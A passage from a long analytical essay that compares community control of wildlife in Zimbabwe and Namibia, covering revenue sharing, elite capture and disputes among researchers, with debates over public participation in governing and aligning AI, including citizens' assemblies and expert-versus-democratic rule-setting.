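They have some evidence that participation can improve a system. In the WeBuildAI project, donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff designed an algorithm for allocating donations. When tested on historical data, it directed more donations to organisations serving poorer areas than the human allocators had. But they concede that many of their nine cases involved sharing knowledge more than power. Some critics fear that citizens' bodies will lack expertise or entrench local prejudice. Their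 reply to these critics is that community governance would complement state regulation.

### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

A third proposal concerns the speed of AI development. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI models to improve more slowly, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), by the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, explains why agreement among chief executives is not enough. The labs are racing one another, and so are the United States and China. American labs and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules on the race between labs.

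Landemore and Tang think such races are closer to a stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma many people describe, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Each would rather share the stag and leaves only out of doubt that the others will stay. In an AI race, the stag is a pace slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare is the lead that one lab or country could gain by racing on.

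Invented numbers make the difference clearer. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one lab.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Lab races | 3 | 2 |

The lab does better to slow down if it is sure its rival will too (a payoff of 4 against 3), and to race if it is sure its rival will race (2 against 0). With these payoffs, it should slow down if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same, so reliable information about the rival can change its choice. But if racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the lab would race however much it trusted its rival. This would be a prisoner's dilemma, and only enforcement would help.

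Landemore and Tang therefore look for assurance, which they think requires verification and a witness whom every side believes. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators access to their systems, but evaluators whom the labs engage to apply the labs' own limits will not reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the labs and national governments. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) made a similar case the year before. In a passage quoted in Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, Landemore also suggests using the companies' own models to ask their users questions.

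*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) places citizen participation in AI policy in a tradition that includes New England town meetings, Indian gram sabhas and East African barazas. The gram sabha, a village meeting open to every adult voter, is close to what Child recommends. A global assembly would not be, because a few people would speak for billions who could neither attend nor question them. However, its members would not be seeking re-election.

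The stag-hunt argument depends on the governments involved preferring a shared slowdown to winning. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has rejected a slowdown, and quotes the president as saying "whoever wins AI, wins." A government that believes this is playing the version of the game with the 5 in it, where winning is better than a shared slowdown. The American public appears to see it differently. In five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

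## The case that participation leaves power where it was

Supporters of full community rights blame most failures on governments that handed over too little. Other scholars largely agree, but doubt that this is accidental. They say those in power choose which subjects to open up and whom to invite, and can end the arrangement when it starts to work against their interests. In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein made a similar complaint about federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods in US cities. She argued that participation without a redistribution of power lets officials say they have considered every side, while only some sides benefit.

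### Decentralisation in name only

In the early 2000s almost all developing countries were moving some powers away from central government, at least half of them in natural resources, according to the Wilson Center's *Waiting for Democracy*. The results were mixed. Jesse Ribot of the World Resources Institute, a Washington research organisation, thought governments had transferred too little power, though some observers concluded they had transferred too much. *When you decentralize, democratize*, an article from the international forestry research centre CIFOR, gives Ribot's conditions. Local governments must be truly democratic and have real power over major decisions, and central governments must not be free to take that power back at will.

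Ribot (2008), in *Building Local Democracy through Natural Resource Interventions*, asks of any transfer of power whether the people who receive it answer to local residents and whether they have enough discretion to act on what residents want. Many reforms meet only one of these conditions. Sometimes residents elect a council that has no real powers. It might, for example, be able to comment on a ministry's logging plan but not to refuse a permit or set a fee, so replacing the councillors would not change the logging. In other cases, real powers go to local people who answer to someone above them, or to nobody. A chief who issues logging permits for as long as the ministry approves has plenty of discretion, but the villagers cannot dismiss the chief.

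Ribot lists what governments have done in the name of democratic decentralisation: privatised resources, moved powers to ministries' branch offices or non-governmental organisations (NGOs), set up committees to run single projects, and held "participatory processes". These measures may bring more residents into decisions, but they can weaken elected local government. A ministry or donor that chooses a local partner gives that partner money and standing. If a new wildlife committee gets the vehicles and the budget, the elected council nearby has less to decide, and residents have less reason to care who sits on the council.

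Ribot therefore disagrees with Murphree and Child about who should hold the rights, because he advises working through elected local government. His case studies cover ten countries, but not Zimbabwe or Namibia. By his reasoning, though, CAMPFIRE chose the right kind of body when it gave the rights to district councils, and Namibia bypassed local government when it created conservancies. Murphree and Child think a district council is too far from the villages that lose crops, and Zimbabwe's record supports them. Although the councils were elected, some paid communities late or not in full. A council election is also about roads, schools and taxes, so it is a poor way to punish councillors over a hunting fee. But conservancy committees do not fully meet Ribot's conditions either. The minister can withdraw their recognition, so they have a reason to please the ministry as well as their members.

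### Why officials keep control of valuable animals

*Patronage or Participation?* (Nelson and Agrawal, 2008) compares wildlife reforms in seven countries in eastern and southern Africa and concludes that the outcome depends mainly on what officials stand to lose. Reforms tend not to be carried out where wildlife is valuable, a central office controls the earnings, and the public has few ways to hold that office to account.

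Their main example is Tanzania. Hunting brought the government's Wildlife Division about $1.5 million in direct payments in 1989 and $10.5 million in 2001. About half of the hunting concessions were on community land, but residents had no formal role in running them. Officials awarded concessions without open tenders, which kept prices low and made the concessions useful for rewarding allies. A review in the 1990s found that a company's performance had little to do with whether it kept its concession.

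In 1998 the government adopted a policy that promised communities a "full mandate" to manage wildlife and benefit from it. The rules that followed set a dozen conditions, limited the communities' rights to three-year terms and left their share of the revenue unclear. The Wildlife Division kept allocating the hunting concessions. Foreign donors had put millions of dollars into the sector, partly to encourage reform, but the government transferred little control.

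Namibia is a harder case for this argument. Its wildlife is valuable too, yet the government let conservancies sell the hunts and keep the income. Nelson and Agrawal can attribute this to differences in central control or accountability, but with three factors and only seven countries, it is easy to find an explanation for each result.

### Who counts as the community

Even a government that wants to share power with a community has to decide who speaks for that community. The political scientists Arun Agrawal and Clark Gibson discussed this problem in *Enchantment and Disenchantment* (1999). They found that advocates of community conservation tended to assume a community was a small place whose members had similar social positions and shared the same norms. They thought each of these assumptions was unreliable. They recommended studying the different interests within a community, how people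 with those interests influence decisions, and the institutions inside and outside the community that shape the outcome.

If a conservancy sets aside a valley for wildlife, a family with a hundred cattle loses its dry-season grazing, while a family with no cattle loses nothing and may gain a job at the lodge. A report that "the community agreed" would hide this difference. Kiaka (2019), in *Environmental (In)Justice in Namibia*, grouped households in ǂKhoadi ǁHôas, a conservancy in the north-west, by their livestock and asked who received the benefits and who bore the costs. Kiaka concluded that the programme distributed both unjustly and that some residents resisted by withdrawing from participation. Sullivan (2003) studied a protest against the creation of another conservancy, but stressed that this one case was not a criticism of the national programme as a whole.

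Critics of the programmes also have to be careful about whom they speak for. In Daily Maverick (2025), a South African news outlet, two networks of communities from six southern African countries accused outsiders of using selected community voices to support their own agendas. The networks said their members had consistently supported trophy hunting where communities drive it and manage it well. The networks have a stronger claim to represent those members than a campaigner abroad does, but a herder who has just lost a calf to a lion may still disagree with the networks' leaders.

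### Rights that depend on hunters and tourists

The programmes in Zimbabwe and Namibia both rely on income from hunting and tourism to make residents want to protect wildlife. Critics call this market-based or neoliberal conservation, and object that the rights are worth only as much as foreign hunters and tourists will pay. Koot, Hebinck and Sullivan, who have long experience of Namibia, note in *Conservation Science and Discursive Violence* (2022) that hunting income varies greatly between conservancies, although the law offers them all the same rights. They also cite research which found that only about 20% of the income from tourism and hunting businesses in the north-east stayed with local organisations and households.

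Cotton and cattle farmers also depend on prices that other people set, and this doesn't make their rights worthless. Dependence on outside markets is a stronger objection where conservation rules limit what else residents can do. A farmer can switch crops when the price of cotton falls, but if tourists stop coming, a herder in a conservancy loses the tourism income and may still have to keep cattle out of the wildlife zone until the members change the plan.

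Conservationists often justify the market approach with the saying that "those who benefit also care". Schneider (2024) disputes this in *Environmentalities of Namibian conservancies*, drawing on almost 300 days of fieldwork in four conservancies in the Kunene region between March 2018 and March 2019, and more than 80 interviews with residents, rangers and conservation staff. Income could lead residents to calculate that a live animal earns them more than a dead one, or to believe in protecting wildlife and restrain themselves even when nobody is watching.

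Schneider found that people's experience of ownership and benefits was only a limited guide to how they behaved towards wildlife. Residents looked for ways to use the conservancy to their own advantage. Schneider connects this with what the political scientist Jean-François Bayart called the "politics of the belly", the use of public positions as a source of income. Weak accountability within the conservancies made this worse, because tensions between global conservation aims and local ones could turn into conflicts among neighbours.

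Four conservancies are too few to show how common this is across Namibia, and a "limited" guide still leaves room for income to have some effect. Schneider also calls it undeniable that conservancies contribute to conservation and rural development, and reports that community conservation brought members nearly US$9 million and supported more than 5,300 jobs in 2017.

### The dispute over who studies Namibia

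Part of the dispute is about the researchers themselves. *Science for Success* (Koot, Hebinck and Sullivan, 2020; printed 2023) examines six papers that presented Namibia's programme as a success, all by people working for the organisations that promote, fund or run it, including WWF. Without alleging fraud, Koot and colleagues argue that people with a stake in a programme may overlook evidence against it, and that others then quote their findings as neutral science. Namibia's professional hunting association, for example, praised one of the papers as "peer reviewed and independently verified", although WWF professionals had written it.

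Another of the papers reported a survey in which 90% of respondents were happy with trophy hunting and 91% opposed a ban. WWF staff surveyed only conservancy members, at conservancy meetings. Many respondents had jobs connected with the conservancy, and those with jobs were more likely to be satisfied. The researchers disclosed all this and called for a broader sample.

The jobs alone cannot explain the result. Suppose half the respondents had them and every one of those was happy with hunting. For the total to reach 90%, 80% of the other half must have been happy too:

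0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 80% = 90%

A bigger problem is that the survey cannot show what the people who stayed away from the meetings thought. They may include those who lost the most cattle or had given up on the conservancy.

Koot and colleagues also question a calculation that members received 32% of conservancy income as game meat, because it priced the meat as if it came from a commercial farm. They point out that the meat is not cash and that conservancies distribute it unequally. The estimate is reasonable for a household that would otherwise have bought the meat, but too high for one that could not have afforded it.

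Two groups of researchers replied in the same journal. According to Koot and colleagues, one group, mostly WWF employees, pointed out that they had been open about the survey's possible bias and said the critics had left out relevant papers. The group also questioned the critics' impartiality. Koot had worked at a community campsite in Namibia and received US$10,000 from WWF Namibia for doctoral fieldwork, Sullivan had been in conflict with people who ran the programme, and some considered the critics' branch of social science anti-capitalist.

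Koot and colleagues accepted that their selection of papers might have introduced bias and that they were critical of market-based conservation, but said that this was different from having an institutional interest in the results. In 2020 they had suggested that the survey did not ask about ethical objections to hunting. In 2022 they acknowledged that it included a short question on why hunting was good or bad, but argued that the question was too brief to support the conclusion that residents had no such objections.

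The other group had demanded a correction or retraction of the 2020 article and threatened legal action for defamation. Koot and several colleagues (2025) have since argued that intimidation of researchers suppresses critical perspectives on conservation. The Namibian Chamber of Environment (NCE), which supports the programme, says that the NGOs supporting conservancies are all independent organisations and that none of Namibia's environmental NGOs works under WWF. That may well be true, but an NGO that is independent of WWF can still depend on the programme's success.

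The critics also have connections. Sullivan was the external examiner of Schneider's doctoral research and co-edited the book in which Schneider's chapter appeared, while Schneider worked closely with two Namibian NGOs. Since discounting everyone with connections would leave few sources, it is better to check how each study chose its respondents and to give extra weight to findings that are awkward for the people reporting them. Examples are the survey team's finding about jobs and Schneider's acknowledgement of what the conservancies have achieved.

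### Consultation for show in AI

Researchers have similarly charged that AI developers consult the public in order to look accountable. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main versions of this charge. In 2022 Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation washing", in which a project takes people's work or opinions without giving them more power. In 2023 Eric Corbett and colleagues applied Arnstein's "ladder" of participation to AI research. The lowest rungs are manipulation and "therapy". The middle rungs are informing, consulting and placating people, and the top rungs are partnership, delegated power and citizen control. Most of the research they examined informed or consulted people. On this scale, Anthropic's 2023 experiment and OpenAI's 2025 study were both consultations.

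Fernando Delgado and colleagues found in 2023 that most participation in AI projects happens after developers have made the core design decisions. A member of the Snohomish County assembly made a similar complaint about the county's existing tools.

Elmqvist and colleagues favour a much stronger form of participation, in which the people who use an AI system or live with its effects have a say in its design, training and use. But they concede that no community process can realistically overcome the barriers of cost and scale to training the largest models. They concentrate on systems that people adapt from those models for places such as schools, farms and factories. Local groups have the most influence over these adapted systems, but the company still makes the decisions about the underlying model.

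The research on wildlife suggests two further questions about these consultations, though applying it to AI is an inference. Ribot's question is whether the participants had any power and whether the people who decided were accountable to them. Neither was true of the Anthropic and OpenAI exercises. Nelson and Agrawal's work suggests asking whether the public had a say in the most valuable decisions. Neither company asked the public about releasing a model, although much of the money depends on that decision. There may be good reasons for this, since release decisions can depend on confidential test results, but a wildlife department can also give technical reasons for keeping control of hunting concessions.

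It is hard to prove that a company consults people only to look accountable, because that is a claim about its motives. OpenAI published the proposals it rejected, which it would have had less reason to do if it cared only about appearances. But participants could not appeal the rejections.

The best defence of the companies is that nobody yet knows how to run such a process well, and that early, non-binding trials are the way to find out. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, binding votes would have imposed the "least scary" rule on users around the world, though the participants had not seen its effect on storytelling. OpenAI's study two years later reduced that risk by asking people to judge actual answers.

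This defence weakens with each trial that leaves the company's authority unchanged. Murphree described a trap in which people are never allowed to decide because they are inexperienced. To avoid it, a developer could start with a small decision, such as one default setting, and promise in advance to adopt whatever a panel chose within stated safety limits. A later panel could reverse a bad choice. Neither Anthropic's experiment nor OpenAI's study included such a promise.

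## The case for outside checks and expert control

When an AI developer lets a panel decide "within stated safety limits", someone else sets those limits. Some researchers think wildlife programmes should work in the same way. Residents would make many decisions, but a few would be made elsewhere, and an outside body would audit the accounts, make sure elections took place and protect neighbouring communities.

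### Local institutions that need support

The main evidence comes from Mahenye, a ward beside Gonarezhou National Park that researchers had long described as a model CAMPFIRE project. For *The Decline of a Model Community-Based Conservation Project*, Balint and Mashinya (2006) interviewed 54 people in 2004 and found that the chief's family had taken over the elected committee and most of the benefits. They concluded that even successful local institutions are fragile and need continuing outside support.

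The timing fits their argument. Foreign donors stopped funding CAMPFIRE in 2000, the NGOs that had trained and overseen the committees withdrew, and the takeover happened that same year. In 2004, NGO staff in Harare still did not know that the project had collapsed, and they told the researchers that the programme's main flaw was incomplete devolution.

Zimbabwe's political and economic crisis also began around 2000, so it could explain the decline instead. Balint and Mashinya think it was only part of the cause. Residents complained openly about national politics but reported no political violence in Mahenye, and the project still had income because trophy hunters are harder to scare off than other tourists. However, the government was giving chiefs, including Mahenye's, pickup trucks and boreholes to win their support before the 2005 election, which may have helped the chief's family stay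 in control. Since the donors left and the crisis began at almost the same time, we can't tell from one ward how much each contributed.

Balint and Mashinya accept, as supporters of full rights argue, that outside control of wildlife has often led to injustice and failed conservation. They also report that the district council had raised its share of the lodge income from 20% to 30%, and that committee members accused it of favouritism in choosing a hunter. Even so, several residents, especially primary school teachers, opposed giving the council's powers to the community because they saw the council as an essential check on local leaders.

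Mahenye never had full rights, so its decline is not evidence that full rights fail. Supporters of full rights also use outside help, as in the Luangwa Valley, where a project audited the village accounts. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the outsiders can ever leave. Murphree expected communities to learn by making decisions, while Balint and Mashinya expect them to go on needing support.

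Temporary supervision can become permanent. Ntuli, Okumu and Muchapondwa (2019), in *Can Local Communities Afford Full Control Over Wildlife Conservation?*, write that Zimbabwe's government first gave councils the rights over wildlife because it feared that communities would wipe out the animals. The government was supposed to hand the rights over to communities in stages as they gained experience, but it never did, because it did not want to lose the revenue.

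They also asked households around Gonarezhou to choose between hypothetical wildlife schemes that differed in who held the rights, who guarded against poachers, how the community made its rules, who governed, and how much each household would pay. Households were willing to pay more than twice as much for a scheme that gave them full control as for the existing one. A policy brief on the study by the research network Environment for Development (2020) recommended that the state only advise. But the study measured what households wanted, not how well they would govern. A household may want the council to give up its powers and still want someone to audit the committee.

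### Animals that cross boundaries

Parks rarely contain the whole area that their animals use. Balint and Mashinya note that animals rely on corridors through neighbouring land to reach the rest. Under a 1982 agreement with park officials, Mahenye's residents kept such corridors open and limited illegal hunting in return for income from trophy hunts.

Local control is difficult along a wildlife corridor because one village's land use can harm the others. Suppose five villages lie along an elephant route and each earns $2,000 a year from hunting. The middle village could earn $3,000 by ploughing up its part of the route. It would gain $1,000, but if the elephants stopped coming, the other four would lose $8,000 between them. If the middle village had full rights over its land, it would have no financial reason to consider that loss.

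The other villages could pay the middle one, say, $1,500 a year to leave the land alone, and all five would be better off. They would need an organisation that covered them all and a way to enforce the agreement. The case for an outside authority is therefore strongest where such agreements are hard to make or keep. The same reasoning applies when one village's choice harms its neighbours, for example if the elephants it welcomes wander into their maize.

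People much further away also care whether elephants survive, and local residents may disagree with them. *Can local communities in Zimbabwe be trusted with wildlife management?* (2008) reports that 62% of CAMPFIRE households did not support preserving a population of 200 elephants, and treats this as one argument against devolution. Yet the study also found that the elephants had a positive net value to CAMPFIRE households, of US$196 a year. Both results can be true if the minority who wanted the elephants valued them highly, in which case a majority vote would remove animals that the households, taken together, valued enough to keep.

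The study suggests outside payments as one remedy. People who want elephants to survive would then help pay for them, which seems fairer than overruling the people whose crops the elephants eat. The households also gave their answers while councils kept much of the income, so the 62% may not hold for communities that keep all of it.

### Quotas and contracts

Some tasks, such as setting hunting quotas, need technical knowledge. The usual quota is half a herd's yearly growth, or 20 for 1,000 elephants growing by 4%. This leaves a margin for error if the count is wrong. The herd would shrink only if it actually numbered fewer than 500, because it would then grow by fewer than 20 a year.

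The margin disappears if several communities count the same herd. Suppose the 1,000 elephants wander through four conservancies, and each conservancy counts them all and sets a quota of 20. Hunters could then shoot 80 a year, twice the number the herd adds. Better training would not help, because each community would have done its sums correctly, so someone has to add up the quotas across all four conservancies.

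Contracts can be just as technical. A hotel company built two lodges in Mahenye under an agreement that eventually paid 12% of the lodges' takings. In 2004 the committee was negotiating to replace this with about 15% of their profits. The new figure looks higher, but a business's profits are much smaller than its takings. For the new contract to pay more, profit would have to exceed 80% of takings:

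0.15 × profit > 0.12 × takings

The lodges were only about 20% full and made no profit, so the community would have received nothing. The committee had no outside adviser. Advice might not have been enough, though, because the committee's chairman was also on the lodges' payroll.

Experts can settle only part of these questions. An ecologist can work out how many elephants hunters may shoot without shrinking the herd, but not whether a district where elephants kill people should have 500 or 1,000. That depends on how much danger people should accept for the animals and the income, and the people in danger have a strong claim to a say in that decision.

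### Experts or the public in AI alignment

Researchers disagree in a similar way about AI alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as they should. These researchers do not discuss wildlife, so the parallels are inferences. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) separate the technical problem of getting a system to follow rules from deciding what the rules should be. In what they call an epistocratic approach, experts in ethics and similar subjects choose the rules, or developers derive them from philosophical theories. In a democratic approach, the people affected choose them.

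Both approaches have to deal with uncertainty, because reasonable people disagree about which rules are right and whether there is a single right answer. If everyone knew which rules were right, a developer could justify them by showing that they were correct. Supporters of the democratic approach hope to justify the rules instead by giving everyone affected a say in them.

One argument for collective decisions is that they lead to better rules, because people know their own interests and large groups can be good judges. Condorcet's jury theorem shows how a large group might judge well. If each voter has a 60% chance of choosing the better of two options, and they judge independently, a majority of three voters will be right about 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 will be right about 2% of the time.

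Steingrüber and Baum point out that real voters rarely meet these conditions, although some versions of the theorem have weaker ones. Experts could also vote among themselves and get the same benefit. And the theorem assumes that there is a right answer, which fits badly with the uncertainty that motivated the democratic approach.

They find another argument more promising, which is that developers may coerce users by building in rules the users do not accept. For example, an AI shopping assistant might refuse to buy meat. For this to justify a democratic approach over an expert one, its supporters have to show four things:

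- Developers can coerce people through the rules they give an AI system.
- Such coercion would be unjustified.
- A democratic process could justify it.
- An expert approach could not prevent it.

Steingrüber and Baum see problems with all four. A user who can easily switch to another assistant, or do without one, is not coerced. Regulators could therefore prevent coercion by ensuring that people can choose between systems with different rules, whoever writes the rules. A democratic process also needs its own rules, such as equal votes, which some people may reject. If people agree on very little, the process may produce too few rules to govern a system, and someone will have to add others that not everyone accepts. Anthropic's 2023 experiment had a similar problem because its scoring favoured agreement and left out statements that divided the participants.

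Experts may also be able to justify their choices under uncertainty. For each action, they could multiply the probability of each moral view by how good or bad the action would be on that view, add the results, and choose the action with the highest total. Suppose they think it 70% likely that buying meat is harmless and worth 1 point to the user, and 30% likely that it is a serious wrong worth −5. Refusing scores 0.

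0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−5) = −0.8

The assistant should then refuse, even though the experts think buying meat is probably harmless. A user who disagreed could fairly ask who chose the probabilities and the −5.

The argument about switching works best for people who choose which AI system to use. A job applicant, for example, cannot switch away from the software an employer uses to reject applications. Steingrüber and Baum themselves conclude that neither approach may be enough alone. They suggest combining expert judgement with public participation on particular questions and preventing any one system from becoming unavoidable.

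### The argument against more participation

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich is one of the most prominent critics of public participation in AI. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), he objects that participation uses a lot of resources, overlaps with existing government and is the wrong response to the injustices its supporters want to correct. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) summarize his central argument in *Beyond Participatory AI*. Participation takes time and money and may lead to worse decisions, so it needs a justification. It could be justified if AI brought new coercion, had pervasive effects on people's lives or drew them into new systems of cooperation, but Himmelreich thinks AI does none of these.

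Suppose a tax office uses software to choose whom to audit. The office can coerce people, and legislators and courts already oversee it, so a citizens' panel on the software would duplicate their work. Himmelreich would rather make the agencies that carry out government decisions more democratic.

Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies cannot avoid AI, because hospitals, banks and courts use it. But people cannot avoid electricity or banking either, and most countries govern these through regulators rather than citizens' panels. The reply therefore supports public control of AI but does not show that citizens have to take part. Their stronger reply is that developers build values into a system when they decide, for example, what counts as a fair result, and legislators who oversee a tax office that uses the system may never see that decision. Maas and Moreno Inglés want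 representative groups to take part, with the power to refuse a system altogether.

Himmelreich's argument also fits public agencies better than AI companies, since no legislature approves OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) draws a lesson from social media, which people found useful but still asked why a handful of firms should control what they could see and say online.

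Another reply is that being heard matters even when it does not change the result. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, describe an experiment in which an algorithm divided goods among a group. Explaining the algorithm's rules did not make people think it fairer, but letting them discuss and change the division did, although 80% of the groups left it as it was. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that people may instead have thought it fairer because they looked for a better division and found none. The participants had the power to change the outcome, so the experiment provides little evidence about consultations without that power.

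*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) makes a more practical objection. Communities might control small, specialised systems, but the largest models take so much money, energy and organisation that only powerful institutions can run them, much like nuclear power stations. This is probably true of running the models, but it doesn't rule out public control over whether they are built. Elected governments decide whether anyone may build a reactor, though few people can operate one.

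### Limits on what the public may choose

Some researchers would not let the public decide certain values. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that AI should not simply reflect what most people prefer. In a survey of Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, about nine in ten people said getting a job through personal connections was common. A model that adapted to this custom would help sustain it. Kazeev and Phan propose a fixed minimum, or "floor", that requires a model to be competent, accurate, honest and lawful everywhere. Above the floor, it could adapt to local views on questions such as how much to rely on family in old age.

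Kazeev and Phan say the requirements in their floor differ from ordinary values because testers can check them against something other than opinion, such as whether a forecast came true. But the floor does not settle every case they want it to. They object to models that endorse hitting children, which parents may lawfully do at home in more than 130 jurisdictions. Medical evidence can show the harm, but deciding that it outweighs what parents want is a value judgement. Kazeev and Phan would publish the floor and let affected communities challenge it, but would not give them a vote on it.

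OpenAI gave a different reason for limits in 2025. Participants in its study judged single answers, without necessarily considering wider effects such as "scaled targeted political persuasion". OpenAI concluded that larger changes to the Model Spec would need more deliberation and expert input. A persuasive essay about a tax may look harmless to someone ranking four answers, but if the model is allowed to write it, a campaign could also use the model to send a million voters messages tailored to their individual fears. As with the elephant corridor, a choice that seems reasonable to one person or village can harm many others.

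This is a good reason not to turn the rankings directly into rules, but it doesn't show that the public cannot judge such risks. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical assembly of 100 British residents who spend 60 hours on how to deal with AI persuasion and hear from experts first. Ovadya and colleagues agree that non-experts should not make technical decisions, but many decisions about AI depend on values.

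They also distinguish levels of public power. At level 1 the public only informs a decision. At level 2 the public's decision takes effect unless the company vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance. At level 3 the company has no veto, though the decision must be feasible and within the agreed subject. At level 4 certain events, such as a planned release, automatically trigger a binding process. At level 5 the public also controls how and when such processes happen. Ovadya and colleagues say that Anthropic's experiment arguably took the company from deciding alone to level 1, and that Anthropic used one of the public's principles to train a model it released. They warn against moving up before participants are well informed and the process can resist manipulation, since a company could otherwise bind itself to a bad decision.

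### What each view predicts

The three views lead to the same predictions in many cases. All of them imply trouble in a district where the council keeps the money and nobody audits it. They differ most over what happens after the law changes or the outsiders leave. If a community with secure rights governs itself well for years without outside help, that supports full rights. If it governs itself well only until the auditors leave, that supports outside checks. If officials find another way to take the money regardless of the law, that supports the critics of participation.

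| | Full community rights | Participation leaves power in place | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Support for wildlife grows when households receive the income directly and decide how to use it. | Officials, companies and better-off residents gain most, and income changes behaviour only a little. | Support depends on covering people's losses, with money from outside where local income is too low. |
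| Capture | Leaders take less when village meetings control the budget. | Well-placed people take the benefits under most arrangements, because the inequality was there before. | Leaders take less while outsiders audit accounts and enforce elections, and more once they stop. |
| Refusal | Communities that can say no get better terms and make sensible choices. | Authorities allow refusal only where little is at stake, or find a way around it. | Refusal works for local matters but can harm others when the effects cross boundaries. |
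| Durability | Programmes last when communities hold complete rights that the government cannot easily take back. | Programmes last as long as they suit the people in power. | Programmes decline when outside support ends, even if communities keep their rights. |

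## Does sharing income win local support?

All three predictions about benefits depend on how much money people actually received.

### What CAMPFIRE earned

Between 1989 and 2001 Zimbabwe's district councils earned US$20.29 million from wildlife, according to Frost and Bond. Safari hunting brought in 89% of it, and at least 60% of the hunting revenue came from elephants. Photographic tourism earned just over 2%, because communal land has fewer animals than the national parks and its wildlife habitat is fragmented. Twelve of the 37 districts with wildlife rights earned 97% of the total.

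The councils passed on US$9.89 million, or 49%, to the wards. They spent 20% on wildlife management and 3% on other things, and kept 12% as their levy. They had not yet allocated the remaining 15%, which earned them interest while inflation reduced the value of what the wards would eventually get. Gokwe North's council was still holding 65.5% of its income, while Gazaland's was holding 1.1%. By 2006 total income had reached nearly US$30 million, of which the wards and villages had received 52%. The wildlife department had originally hoped to raise their share to 80%.

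About 121,550 households lived in the wards that produced the wildlife income. If they had shared all the money equally, each would have received:

US$9.89 million ÷ 121,550 households ÷ 13 years ≈ US$6 a year

This figure is slightly too high, because some councils also paid wards that had no wildlife. It is also more than most households could have expected, since a few wards earned far more than the rest. Frost and Bond calculate that the share per household in the median ward was US$20.11 in 1989, when only 16 wards took part, most of them rich in wildlife, and US$2.10 in 1998, when 95 took part. Even in 1999, the programme's best year, the average share was US$59 in Nyaminyami, one of the top-earning districts, and US$10 in Binga, whose council paid every ward. In most wards, wildlife added about 10% to what households earned from farming.

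These shares are mostly notional, because wards rarely paid households directly. The pooled sums were larger, with half the wards receiving more than US$27,152 over the 13 years and one receiving US$801,042. Frost and Bond think this pooled money is why some communities accepted limits on clearing land even though each household gained so little. Neighbours who wanted a clinic put pressure on those who would rather have ploughed. A critic could object that the communities were paying for schools and clinics that the state should have provided. Frost and Bond reply that this may have been quicker than waiting for the government, and that it gave people a sense of responsibility for their own development.

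### Paying households before projects

When a council builds a classroom with hunting money, parents cannot easily tell that the money came from elephants, how much there was or what else it could have bought. Brian Child recommends paying households first and asking them for contributions afterwards to avoid this, as the village of Chikwarakwara did.

Chikwarakwara's households together put Z$25,330 of their hunting money towards the grinding mill and Z$4,470 towards the school, and kept the other half. If a council had bought the mill and distributed the rest, no household would have known that the mill had cost it Z$170, and few would have had a reason to ask whether it was worth it. A household that has received Z$400 from hunting also knows what it would lose if the animals disappeared.

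The method needs a payment large enough to be worth collecting. In 1998 a household in a typical ward would have received US$2.10 and then discussed how much of it to give back. Giving is also not entirely voluntary, since anyone who refuses to put money in the bucket does so in front of the neighbours. The accounts of Chikwarakwara come mainly from people who promoted the method, and they cover a single village that received an unusually large payment. They are good evidence that villagers can manage a budget in public, but weaker evidence that doing so protects wildlife.

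### Namibia's wages, payouts and meat

Namibia publishes fuller accounts. In 2023 its conservancies generated N$166.9 million (about US$9 million) in cash and in-kind benefits, according to MEFT and NACSO. Tourism brought in N$111.2 million and hunting N$49.0 million, excluding meat. The total breaks down as follows, with percentages rounded.

| Form | N$ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 90.5 | 54% |
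| Cash payouts and community projects | 28.0 | 17% |
| Game meat | 2.4 | 1% |
| Everything else, such as offices and vehicles | 45.9 | 27% |

Tourism lodges paid most of the wages. The programme supported 2,340 jobs, some part-time or seasonal, which is about one for every 105 residents. Per resident, cash payouts and projects came to about N$115 (US$6) and the meat to less than 400 grams. The average job paid roughly N$39,000, as much as the payouts and projects for some 340 people.

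Averages understate how much small payments can help a poor household. A cash payout may be only a few hundred Namibian dollars, perhaps the price of a goat, according to Community Conservation Namibia, a website run by the ministry and NACSO. In Nyae Nyae, where the Ju/'hoan San had lived by hunting and gathering, people use the yearly payment to buy maize meal and clothes, and having clothes allows children to go to school. Several conservancies in the Zambezi Region bought electricity transformers instead of paying cash. Households must pay for their own connections, so the poorest may gain least.

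Only 13 of the 77 conservancies that submitted financial reports for 2023 met the ministry's target of spending half their income on community benefits. MEFT and NACSO blame budgets that give benefits low priority, and members who approve budgets but do not hold committees to them. They warn that the programme may fail to meet its aims unless this changes. But conservancies have to pay their game guards first, and only 61% could cover their running costs from their own income. Community Conservation Namibia says that about 20% of income goes to benefits on average, and suggests a more modest goal of 30%.

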